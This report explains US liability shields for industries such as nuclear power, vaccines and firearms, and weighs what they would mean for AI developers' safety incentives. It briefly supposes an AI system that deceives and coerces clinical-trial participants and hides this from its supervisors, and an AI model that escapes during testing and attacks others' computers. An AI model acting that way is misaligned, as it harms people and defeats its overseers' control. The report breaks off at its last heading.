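# Liability Shields for Emerging Technologies and the Prospects for AI Developers

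## What a liability shield is

A liability shield is a statute that removes or limits an industry's duty to pay for the harm it causes. In the United States, people hurt by a product or service can usually sue whoever hurt them. Since the 1950s, Congress has made exceptions for nuclear power plants, vaccine makers, internet platforms, gun manufacturers and several other industries. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have no general exception, though legislators have proposed some. Following one lawsuit that no shield prevented helps explain what shields do.

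### An ordinary lawsuit

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and adjusts speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 miles an hour, though Autopilot alone would have held the car to 45 on that road. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe but sounded no alert about them and never applied its emergency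 brakes.

Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in 2021, Angulo sued in 2022, and the court joined the two cases. Neither plaintiff needed an official's permission to sue. Tort suits are civil actions between private parties, and a lawyer working for a share of the award commonly takes around a third of it, according to CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a chapter of a law-school textbook. Neither victim had bought anything from Tesla. In the nineteenth century that would have been a serious obstacle, because courts allowed most claims over defective products only from people who had a contract with the seller. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, credits an early twentieth-century case, *MacPherson v. Buick*, with breaking that rule and letting people who were not part of the sale sue the manufacturer for negligence.

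Tort law, the body of rules on wrongful injury, determined what the plaintiffs had to prove. Most of it is state law, and judges rather than legislatures made most of it, case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes: to compensate the injured, to deter harmful conduct and to punish.

The most common claim is negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that an injury followed, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen that sort of harm. A negligence case against McGee would have been easy, since he told the emergency operator that he had not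 been looking.

The main claims against Tesla rested on strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was. Product liability is the best-known example. A plaintiff has to show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the injured person can.

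A product can be defective because of how a particular item was made, how the whole line was designed, or its warnings. The plaintiffs alleged all three, along with negligent misrepresentation. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom let the design and warning claims go to a jury, along with a request for punitive damages. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. On the design claim, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* summarizes the court's view that a reasonable jury could call that a defect. On the warning claim, Tesla could point to several pages of cautions in the same manual, but the parties disagreed about whether McGee had read them.

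In August 2025 the jury found for the plaintiffs and set compensatory damages at $129 million (Reuters, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). Compensatory damages are meant to make up for the losses of the injured, which can include pain and suffering as well as bills and lost wages. Jurors assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, so Tesla owed $42.6 million: $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant, so the verdict did not oblige anyone to pay his share. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which serve only to punish especially bad conduct.

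Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". She refused in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and the case went to a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The page also records a brief from July 2026, more than seven years after the crash, in which the Chamber and its allies attacked both the liability finding and the size of the punitive award.

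Ordinary tort law also limits recovery. If Angulo had been partly to blame, he would have recovered less in most states and possibly nothing. Four states and the District of Columbia bar recovery by a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault, and 33 states do so when the plaintiff's share of the fault reaches about half, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. These rules apply to every defendant, whereas a legislature grants a shield to a particular industry or activity.

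### What each form takes, and what it gives back

Congress has wide freedom to create liability shields. It must act under a constitutional power, usually its power over interstate commerce, but it does not have to compensate people for taking away their right to sue. When the Supreme Court upheld the nuclear industry's shield in 1978, it reasoned that nobody has a "vested interest" in judge-made rules and that legislatures may abolish old rights for a legitimate purpose.

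Haykel sorts the possible responses to harm from AI systems into a stick (tort liability), a carrot (immunity that a firm earns through audits or disclosure) and a net (compensation without fault). The scheme is useful, but it omits the bluntest shields, which require nothing from the industry in return.

Immunity, the simplest of these shields, bars a whole class of lawsuits. Under the 2005 firearms statute, someone shot by a criminal generally cannot sue the gun's manufacturer over the criminal's act. The statute has six exceptions, including one for sellers who negligently entrust a gun to someone dangerous. If no exception applies, the victim can sue only the shooter, and that claim may be worth little. Under a similar rule for driver-assistance systems, Angulo would have had a claim only against McGee.

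A statute of repose is an immunity that begins when a product reaches a certain age, which for small aircraft is 18 years. Someone hurt by a defect in a 17-year-old plane has a full claim against the manufacturer, but someone hurt by the same defect two years later has none, though either may still sue a careless pilot or mechanic. The repose period runs from the sale, so it can extinguish a claim before anyone is hurt, whereas a statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing that normally runs from the injury or its discovery.

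A liability cap preserves the right to sue but limits the total that victims can recover. It reduces their compensation only when an accident is large enough for damages to exceed the cap. In 1997, Congress limited what all the passengers in a single rail accident could recover, including punitive damages, to $200 million, which is less than the Florida jury awarded for harm to two people. The cap on nuclear accidents is far higher, at about $16.3 billion for one reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) compares it with the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation and damage to the public exceeded $90 billion by press accounts. The American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion, and victims would have to ask Congress for the rest.

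In return for capping what victims can recover, the nuclear statute requires reactor owners to carry insurance and the owners of all large reactors to contribute money after a major accident, so there should be enough to pay claims up to the cap. After a severe radioactive release, owners must also waive most of their legal defences.

The same statute uses channelling, which places all liability for an accident on one party and spares its suppliers. In the strict version, found in the international nuclear conventions, an injured neighbour can sue only the plant's operator. In the American version, the neighbour may still sue a supplier, but the coverage that the reactor's owner must carry pays the award, up to the cap. Either way, the source of the money is the same whether a faulty valve or an operator's mistake caused the release. How well channelling serves victims depends on the resources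 of the party that bears the liability. It works when that party is a utility with compulsory insurance, but it would have worked badly in Key Largo if the law had channelled all liability to McGee.

Under an indemnity, the government promises to pay damages that a firm would otherwise owe. This need not reduce what the injured person recovers, because taxpayers bear the loss. The Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors who run its nuclear sites for all their liability. It can still fine them for safety violations, presumably because the threat of damages no longer deters them much.

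An arrangement similar to indemnity makes the United States the defendant in the firm's place, but it limits plaintiffs' claims. They cannot collect punitive damages from the government or sue it over its policy decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Reform Legislation* counts more than 50 statutes in which Congress treats non-employees as federal employees for this purpose.

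A no-fault fund, which pays injured people without proof that anybody did wrong, is the most generous exchange, at least on paper. People who believe a childhood vaccine injured them must apply to such a fund before they can sue the maker. A tax on vaccines finances it, and it pays no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. Someone in Angulo's position would give up the prospect of millions and of seeing the company punished, but he would not have to prove a defect or wait for an appeal. The fund for emergency medical products is less secure, because it pays only if Congress puts money into it.

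A firm earns a safe harbor by meeting stated conditions. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company that sells anti-terrorism technology can submit it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. If the Secretary approves it, people who sue over an attack in which the technology was in use cannot win punitive damages. The safe harbor benefits the public at large through safer products, rather than the person who was hurt. That benefit depends on the quality of the test the firm had to pass. Haykel doubts that the science of AI reliability is mature enough to support such a test, an objection that is relevant to several current AI bills.

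Preemption, finally, is the rule that federal law overrides state law. Because tort law is mostly state law, nearly every federal shield relies on preemption, but preemption can also act as a shield on its own. Which claims it blocks depends on the wording of the federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes two suits in which patients with private Medicare plans alleged that their insurers had used an AI model instead of doctors to decide what care to cover. In both, the courts held that the Medicare statute preempted the patients' claims under state consumer-protection law. Some other claims, such as breach of contract, survived. People whose claims are preempted get no remedy in exchange unless the federal law provides one.

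Real statutes mix these forms. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) identifies channelling, pooled funds and strict liability as the parts of older schemes, such as nuclear and vaccine law, that might carry over to cross-border AI harms. The table lists the main federal shields.

| Year | Statute | Whom it protects | Form | What injured people get instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Price-Anderson Act | Nuclear plant owners and their suppliers | Cap, channelling, indemnity | Insurance and industry payments of up to about $16.3 billion per reactor accident; Congress decides on anything beyond |
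| 1986 | National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act | Makers and administrators of listed vaccines | No-fault fund that claimants must try first; limits on later suits | Payments from the fund |
| 1994 | General Aviation Revitalization Act | Makers of small aircraft | Statute of repose (18 years) | Nothing |
| 1996 | Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act | Internet platforms, for what their users post | Immunity | Nothing; a claim against the user remains |
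| 1998 | Biomaterials Access Assurance Act | Suppliers of materials and parts for medical implants | Immunity, unless the supply broke its specifications | Nothing; a claim against the implant's maker remains |
| 2001 | Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act | Airlines and others facing claims over the September 11 attacks | Cap at the defendant's insurance coverage; no-fault fund | Payments from a federal fund, for those who chose it over a lawsuit |
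| 2002 | SAFETY Act | Sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology | Safe harbor, preemption | A federal claim with narrower damages |
| 2005 | Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act | Makers and sellers of guns and ammunition | Immunity for criminal misuse, with six exceptions | Nothing |
| 2005 | Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act | Makers, distributors and prescribers of emergency medical products | Immunity, except for willful misconduct | Payments from a fund, if Congress finances it |

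### Laws that only officials can enforce

Legislatures often create a new duty and leave its enforcement to the state attorney general. Such a law resembles a liability shield but is not one. It has no private right of action, meaning that an injured person cannot sue under it. Enforcement varies widely. State attorneys general are the main enforcers of the consumer-protection statutes that every state has, but many of those statutes also let consumers sue, and Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans lets any person aggrieved by a violation sue.

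Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to keep a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide, and lets only its attorney general enforce the rule. A bereaved family could not sue the company merely for lacking a plan, but it could still sue for negligence, defective design or failure to warn, as it could before the law passed. In some states, the family could also offer the missing plan as evidence of negligence.

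To turn that law into a shield, the legislature would have to add a clause, such as one that makes compliance a defence in tort suits or one that makes the official remedy exclusive. The firearms statute does the reverse. It blocks most suits by victims of gun crime but expressly preserves the federal firearms bureau's power to bring proceedings. When a company or its critics describe an AI law as limiting liability, the claim can be checked against what the law says about other lawsuits, because the absence of a private right of action is little evidence of a shield.

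The rest of this report considers two questions. The first is what persuades lawmakers to grant a shield. Four of the nine statutes in the table came with a compensation fund for the injured, and it is far from obvious why vaccine makers had to accept one when the makers of guns and small planes did not. The second is how a shield affects safety. If the prospect of a verdict like the one in Florida makes companies more careful, removing that prospect should make them less careful, unless regulators, insurers or customers put pressure on them instead.

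## What economic models predict about safety spending

To work out whether a shield makes companies less careful, economists usually start from a simple model of accidents. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the standard version. A company spends an amount x on care each year, and the more it spends, the lower the chance p(x) of an accident. If an accident happens, the company pays L. It chooses the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

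x + p(x)L

In economic models of liability, a company that considers only its own money chooses the level of safety spending that minimizes its total cost. That total is the cost of care plus the average yearly bill for accidents, which economists call expected damages. If the company must pay for the full harm, its total cost equals what accidents and their prevention cost society as a whole, so it will spend the right amount. If a statute limits its liability to less than the harm, it will tend to spend too little.

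Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm and has a 2% chance of happening in any year. A precaution costing $60 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. A company that must pay for all the harm expects damages of $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The company takes the precaution because spending $60 million reduces its expected damages by $100 million.

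If a legislature caps liability at $1 billion, the precaution reduces the company's expected damages only from $20 million to $10 million, so a sensible company would not pay $60 million for it. Without the precaution, the public faces twice the risk. The break-even cap is $6 billion, because 1% of $6 billion is $60 million. The table shows the company's yearly costs under strict liability.

| Most the company can lose in an accident | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Does it buy the precaution? |
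|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (full liability) | $200 million | $160 million | Yes |
| $6 billion (cap) | $120 million | $120 million | Indifferent |
| $5 billion (all its assets) | $100 million | $110 million | No |
| $1 billion (cap) | $20 million | $70 million | No |
| Nothing (immunity) | $0 | $60 million | No |

A cap of $7 billion would change nothing if only one precaution were available, but real companies can choose among many, large and small. They keep spending on precautions until the last dollar reduces expected damages by just one dollar, or −p′(x)L = 1. Since the first dollars normally buy the biggest reductions in risk, a company with a lower L stops after spending less. Any cap below the harm therefore reduces care somewhat.

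Full liability does not require every possible precaution either. If spending another $60 million would cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.6%, it would reduce expected harm by only $40 million, so society is better off without that spending.

A cap also affects whether the company can operate profitably. Suppose the product earns $150 million a year before any accident costs. Under full liability, the company would lose $10 million a year and close. Under the $1 billion cap, it expects to make $130 million a year, while other people bear $180 million a year in uncompensated harm.

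### Companies that cannot pay

Bankruptcy limits a company's liability much as a statutory cap does. A company with $5 billion in assets cannot lose more than $5 billion, so it skips the precaution even though no statute protects it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Dari-Mattiacci (2004) also applies the term to companies protected by a statutory limit. The lower limit determines the company's choice, so a $7 billion cap does not change the incentives of a company worth $5 billion.

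The problem is milder under negligence, where a company that took the precaution owes nothing. The $5 billion company then takes the precaution, because it costs $60 million and avoids $100 million in expected damages. The break-even limit falls from $6 billion to $3 billion. This assumes that a careless company pays for every accident. If courts excuse it from paying for the half of accidents that the precaution would not have prevented, the break-even limit returns to $6 billion.

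Another complication is that a company close to bankruptcy pays for safety measures partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect, so those measures cost it less. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, credits this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard. The effect is small for rare disasters. In the example, it lowers the break-even level of assets from $6 billion to $5.94 billion.

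A company also has some control over how much it has to lose. According to *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006), a business owner will tend to borrow too much from secured lenders because they get paid before accident victims in a bankruptcy.

One remedy, which Shavell (2005) considers, is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before engaging in a dangerous activity. Another is compulsory insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes setting a liability cap well above what AI developers could pay themselves and making them insure up to it. If the $5 billion company had to insure against $8 billion in damages, a fair premium would be $160 million without the precaution and $80 million with it. Spending $60 million on the precaution would therefore save the company $80 million in premiums. In this example, a cap with compulsory insurance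 produces more care than unlimited liability did. This result depends on the insurer being able to check whether the company took the precaution, and a later section covers how well insurers do that.

A third proposal would make rival AI companies pay whatever the responsible company cannot, each in proportion to how risky it is (summarized in Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Victims would clearly gain, but the company at fault would still lose only its own $5 billion, so any gain in safety would have to come from rivals monitoring and pressuring it.

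How far the judgment-proof problem applies to AI depends on the size of the accident. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds little evidence of it among the major developers, but he tests them against losses that private insurers could cover, which he puts at no more than $20 billion. An essay in the magazine Noema considers an AI system that kills a million people. No company could pay for that, and once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger they get.

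### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 2% and the 1% in the example are invented. Nobody has measured p(x) for a catastrophic AI accident, so the model can show whether a cap raises or lowers safety spending, but not whether any particular cap is low enough to matter much. It also can't show how strongly real companies respond. In 2002, Shavell described the research on how liability affects accidents as somewhat limited.

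The example also assumes that accidents cost the company money only through lawsuits. If the victims are customers who understand the risk, they will pay less for a dangerous product, so the company may buy the precaution even with a shield. Strangers don't buy the product, so they can't influence the company this way. Trout concludes in a review of the theory that liability matters less for accidents to customers than for accidents to third parties, though it matters more for customers when they cannot judge how safe a product is. By that reasoning, shielding a developer from liability for a chatbot's bad advice would harm safety less than shielding it from liability for an AI model that escapes during testing and attacks other people's computers.

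Finally, real managers may not weigh risks as the model assumes. Trout notes that managers stay in their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so a disaster with a 1% yearly chance will probably happen after they leave. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. If managers already ignore rare disasters, a shield removes only a weak incentive.

### Protection that a company has to earn

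Suppose a safe harbor lets the company escape all liability by publishing a safety report, which costs $1 million. The company will publish the report and skip the precaution it would have bought under ordinary liability, for a total cost of $1 million instead of $160 million. The yearly chance of an accident then goes back up to 2%.

If protection depends on taking the precaution itself, the company spends $60 million and the chance falls to 1%, the same as under full liability. But the victims of the remaining accidents bear an expected $100 million a year, and the company has no reason to look for anything better. If engineers discover a $10 million technique that would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, a fully liable company will adopt it to save $50 million in expected damages, but a protected one can wait until someone changes the conditions. This distinction is relevant to Illinois SB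 3444, a bill that would tie protection for AI developers to published safety reports.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that better documentation would make frontier AI development safer, but much of their argument relies on courts. Voluntary safety standards have some legal force because a court can use them to decide whether a company was negligent. Courts can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver counted as negligence although most tugs had none. A safe harbor that grants immunity in return for safety documents prevents the lawsuits in which those documents would have mattered. Kierans and colleagues also warn against checkbox compliance, which they see in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima.

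### The case for a shield

The same model can support a shield when a company cannot charge everyone who benefits from its product. A vaccine, for instance, also protects people who never took it. Suppose the product in the example, which earns $150 million a year, also provides $100 million of benefits to people who pay nothing. Accidents and precautions cost $160 million a year, so under full liability the company would lose $10 million a year and still close. Society would then lose a product whose total benefits, $250 million a year, exceed those costs.

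With a $1 billion cap, the company keeps selling the product but doesn't buy the precaution. Society gains $50 million a year, which is $250 million in benefits minus $200 million in accident losses. Full liability combined with a $20 million subsidy raises the gain to $90 million, because the company stays open and buys the precaution. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes this argument for AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that governments should reward useful kinds of AI development with grants, tax credits and prizes, and calls the freedom to impose risks on others a poorly targeted subsidy.

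A safe harbor that requires the precaution also yields $90 million, without public spending. This is probably the best argument for a shield in the model, although accident victims bear the cost.

Court error is another reason to limit liability. If juries tend to award twice the true harm, a further $60 million precaution that prevents only $40 million of harm will save the company $80 million in damages. The company will either take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent or leave the market. A cap at the true harm of $10 billion would correct this without weakening any useful incentive, but legislators would need to know the true harm to set the cap, and it would not stop juries from blaming the wrong company.

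Suppliers have a stronger complaint. Suppose a company worth $50 billion earns $500,000 a year selling valves for the product. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of having to pay the whole $10 billion costs it an average of $1 million a year, so it will stop selling valves, however good they are. This mostly affects big suppliers with small sales, because a small workshop has few assets to lose. Channelling liability to the product's maker keeps the supplier in the market, and the maker can still require good valves in the contract.

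Contracts alone may not lead developers to invest enough in safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to AI supply chains to argue that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, which alone bear the cost of accidents. The developer has some reason to invest in safety, because the businesses will pay more for a safer model. But its fees do not capture the full value of that safety, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic output, not catastrophes.

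### When users can be careful too

The example so far assumes that only the company can prevent accidents. Suppose instead that the potential victims are the product's users, and they could spend $30 million a year on checks that lower the chance of an accident by half a percentage point. Those checks would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so ideally both the company and the users would take care, and the chance of an accident would be 0.5%.

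If the company compensates users in full, users have no financial reason to check anything, and the chance of a loss is 1%. If the company has immunity, users check but the company drops its precaution, and the chance is 1.5%. Splitting the loss evenly is worse than either, because the company would have to spend $60 million to save $50 million, and users would have to spend $30 million to save $25 million. Neither takes precautions, so the chance stays at 2%.

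*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok 2008) gives the general version. If the maker bears a share s of the loss from an accident, it saves only that share of the losses its care prevents, and the user saves the rest. No split gives both sides the full benefit of their own care. A shield lowers s, which makes the maker less careful and the user more careful, so the number of accidents may rise or fall. In the example, immunity makes the product less safe, but it would have made the product safer if the users' checks had lowered the chance of an accident by 1.5 percentage points. Helland and Tabarrok designed their model for small aircraft, whose pilots can do a lot to prevent a crash. A later section gives their results.

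Tort law can encourage users to be careful without a liability shield. Shavell shows that if users lose their claim whenever they fail to take reasonable care, both sides will take care, provided that courts set the standard correctly. Fear of injury also encourages care, since money never fully makes up for being hurt. The argument that shields encourage victims to be careful also applies only when victims can reduce the risk. A programmer can test the code that an AI model writes, but the couple standing beside the parked Tahoe in Key Largo had no comparable way to protect themselves.

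### Regulation in place of liability

If a regulator orders the company to take the $60 million precaution, the cap no longer affects that decision. Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares regulation with liability. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they might do, or when victims would struggle to identify who hurt them. Liability is better suited to risks that companies understand better than officials do, and it is also cheaper to run because courts get involved only after something goes wrong.

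A legislature could therefore grant a shield and rely on a regulator for safety, which works as long as the regulator knows which precautions to order. If nobody has told the regulator about the $10 million technique, the company with a $1 billion cap will not disclose it, because using it would save the company only $5 million. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation should usually work together. Regulators can then set a lower minimum than they would need alone, and the threat of lawsuits makes companies go beyond it where that is worthwhile.

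For AI, Weil accepts that rules are good at spreading established safety practices. But he objects that no one yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so companies need a reason to keep searching. A Lawfare article adds that the technology may change before a rule takes effect. For example, a requirement to audit models above a certain size would miss smaller models that later became dangerous. Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that tort law adapts slowly and cannot deal with very large harms.

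### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) agrees that existing tort law fails for the largest harms. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the risk of a catastrophe, so that companies pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

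Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm for which no one could ever collect damages, $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm the company could pay for. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is high if precautions against that injury would also make the catastrophe much less likely, and EA is the average of this value across all such injuries. A company would therefore save little by preventing only small, embarrassing accidents.

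The law is an immediate obstacle because courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are many times the compensatory damages. The Florida jury's punitive award was less than five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, while the ratio in the clinical-trial case would be 200 to 1. Weil thinks that state courts can change these rules but that legislation is more likely to do so.

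Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that smaller harms related to a catastrophe may be hard to find, that juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that companies might respond by hiring better lawyers. Weil answers that regulators would also have to estimate the risk, and that a jury at least has seen how the system failed. But he also says that the jury may use that failure only to decide which dangers to examine, and must estimate their probability from what the company knew, or should have known, when it acted.

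The proposal also needs near misses to happen. If the clinical-trial failure had only a 1-in-10 chance of happening, the company would have counted a possible $2 billion award as a cost of $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. The formula can correct for this, because CT is expected harm, but the award would then grow to $20 billion, which might bankrupt the company and bring back the original problem. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that the scheme would work poorly if companies expected few warning shots. He also accepts that companies might try to eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe, which is why he emphasizes the last fraction in the formula. He would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

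Trout's alternative is to charge for the risk in advance. Developers would pay the government a fee each time they trained a large model, and in return the government would indemnify them against disasters that no private insurer could cover. The fee would depend on how large experts estimated the risk to be in a regular survey. Developers would take part in the survey, but Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee, since it would want to understate the danger. This could increase spending on safety, because a developer that reduced the risk would pay less. The government's indemnity for nuclear plants gave operators no such reward, because its fees depended on a plant's maximum power output and not on how carefully the operator ran it.

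## Why legislatures grant shields

In the economic model, a shield makes sense when a product benefits the public at large and its maker could not otherwise afford to sell it. Legislatures do not necessarily decide on that basis. The companies that would benefit lobby for a shield, trial lawyers lobby against it, and a crisis or deadline can determine whether a bill passes. These explanations are compatible. Deng and Zanjani (2018), in *What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?*, point out that lobbyists may simply reinforce a push for change that legislators already consider in the public interest.

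### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

Suppose a shield would save five companies $100 million a year in damages, at the expense of future accident victims in a population of 100 million. Each company would gain $20 million a year, enough to justify hiring lobbyists, while each member of the public would lose an expected $1, too little to justify reading the bill. Anyone who campaigned against the shield would do all the work for a tiny share of the benefit, so most people leave it to others. The economist Mancur Olson described this free-rider problem in 1965. *Politico-Economic Determinants of Tort Reforms in Medical Malpractice* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015) cites it as a reason not to expect liability law simply to follow what voters want.

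Liability shields are an extreme case because the main losers don't know they will lose. Companies that buy steel know that a tariff will cost them money, but people who will be injured by a defective product in ten years don't know that a bill limiting liability for it affects them.

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally get the regulation they want. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* quotes his claim that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Fifty years later, a reassessment in the online publication ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler's rule has exceptions, since some industries that want a liability shield do not have one.

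Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* formalizes Stigler's argument in a model that helps explain why liability shields have limits. Taking money from one group for another provokes opposition, and the winners have to spend resources to quiet it, so they take less than they could. Applied to liability, this suggests that an industry will often settle for a cap or a list of exceptions when complete immunity would provoke too much opposition.

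Opposition to a liability shield is weakest when the people it harms cannot vote. Campbell, Kessler and Shepherd (1995), in *The Causes and Effects of Liability Reform*, give the example of Hawaii, which freed hotels and other landowners from liability for injuries during recreational use of land and beaches. One guest who broke their neck on a hotel's beach could not hold the hotel liable. Many hotel guests, unlike the hotel owners, do not vote in Hawaii. Campbell and colleagues also tested whether states that export more of their manufactured goods limit liability more often, and the direction of the result varied by law.

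### Lawyers on the other side

An industry that wants a liability shield usually faces an organised opponent with much money at stake, unlike many industries that want other favours from a legislature. Trial lawyers represent injured people for about a third of the award, so a shield that eliminates $100 million a year in damages would cost them roughly $33 million a year. That gives them a reason to oppose the shield on behalf of people who do not yet know they will be hurt.

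In *Public Choice and Tort Reform*, Rubin, an economist critical of modern tort law, argues that the lawyers have an easier task than businesses because they can oppose every limit on liability, while businesses disagree about which limits they want. Rubin takes an example from the legal scholar Richard Epstein. Drug companies would like approval by the Food and Drug Administration to count as a defence in court, but that would do nothing for chemical companies. Rubin thinks Epstein overstated the point, since all businesses gain from lower damages and from limits on class actions. But the point applies fully to a shield for a single industry, because other businesses gain little from it directly.

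The trial lawyers' association has also found a way around its own free-rider problem by giving members things they can use, such as documents that defendants handed over in earlier cases. Even the lawyers who defend companies have a stake in litigation. Rubin cites an estimate that by 2004 they had earned $21 billion from asbestos cases, slightly more than the $20 billion that went to the plaintiffs' side.

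Lawyers have traditionally done best in court, and businesses have done best in legislatures. Rubin and two co-authors found that judges made the main changes that expanded product liability, such as dropping the rule that only a buyer could sue. Legislatures passed many of the later limits, and lawyers then challenged some in state supreme courts. *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages* (Miceli and Stone, 2010) notes that courts in Alabama and Ohio struck down caps for violating the state constitution. Federal law can preempt state constitutions, which gives an industry a good reason to seek a shield from Congress.

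Some opponents of shields are legislators themselves. Around a third of House members have worked as attorneys. *The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015) examines votes on tort bills between 1995 and 2014. In Congress, attorneys were 7.3 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar members to support limits on lawsuits, and in state legislatures the gap was 6.9 points. Attorneys did not vote distinctively on a random sample of other issues, so self-interest is a plausible explanation. Party matters far more, though. In congressional votes on malpractice bills, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was almost 90 points.

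Plaintiffs' lawyers do not always represent victims' interests. A no-fault fund leaves these lawyers with much less work, so they may oppose replacing lawsuits with a fund even when their future clients would accept the exchange.

### Keeping a useful product on the market

In the public-interest account, legislators look for failures in the legal system and try to correct them. They would grant a shield to an industry whose product society needs and whose liability costs could drive it out of business. Legislators cannot easily check whether a company will really leave the market, and one that would stay anyway has every reason to say that it will leave. The claim is more believable when other suppliers have already left or insurers have cancelled their policies.

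Miceli and Stone developed a public-interest explanation for one kind of limit, the cap on punitive damages, and then tested it. They start from the problem that some companies escape liability because victims cannot prove who harmed them. If an accident does harm D and the chance of a successful claim is q, the right punitive award is

P = D × (1 − q) / q

If an accident causes $1 million in harm and a claim has a one-in-four chance of success, the formula sets punitive damages at $3 million. The company then pays a total of $4 million a quarter of the time, so its expected payment equals the harm. This reasoning rules out a cap only if litigation costs are ignored. Larger awards attract more lawsuits, and beyond some point the additional lawsuits cost society more than the accidents they prevent, so a cap becomes worthwhile. A cap should be more attractive where litigation is expensive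 and less attractive where accidents do more damage.

Miceli and Stone compared 40 states from 1981 to 2007. States that spent more per person on courts and legal services were more likely to adopt a cap, and states with higher output per person, where accidents presumably cost more, were less likely to. Both results fit the theory, but the measures are crude. The spending figures include criminal courts, and rich states differ from poor ones in many ways besides the cost of accidents. The link with court spending was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

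### Crises, committees and must-pass bills

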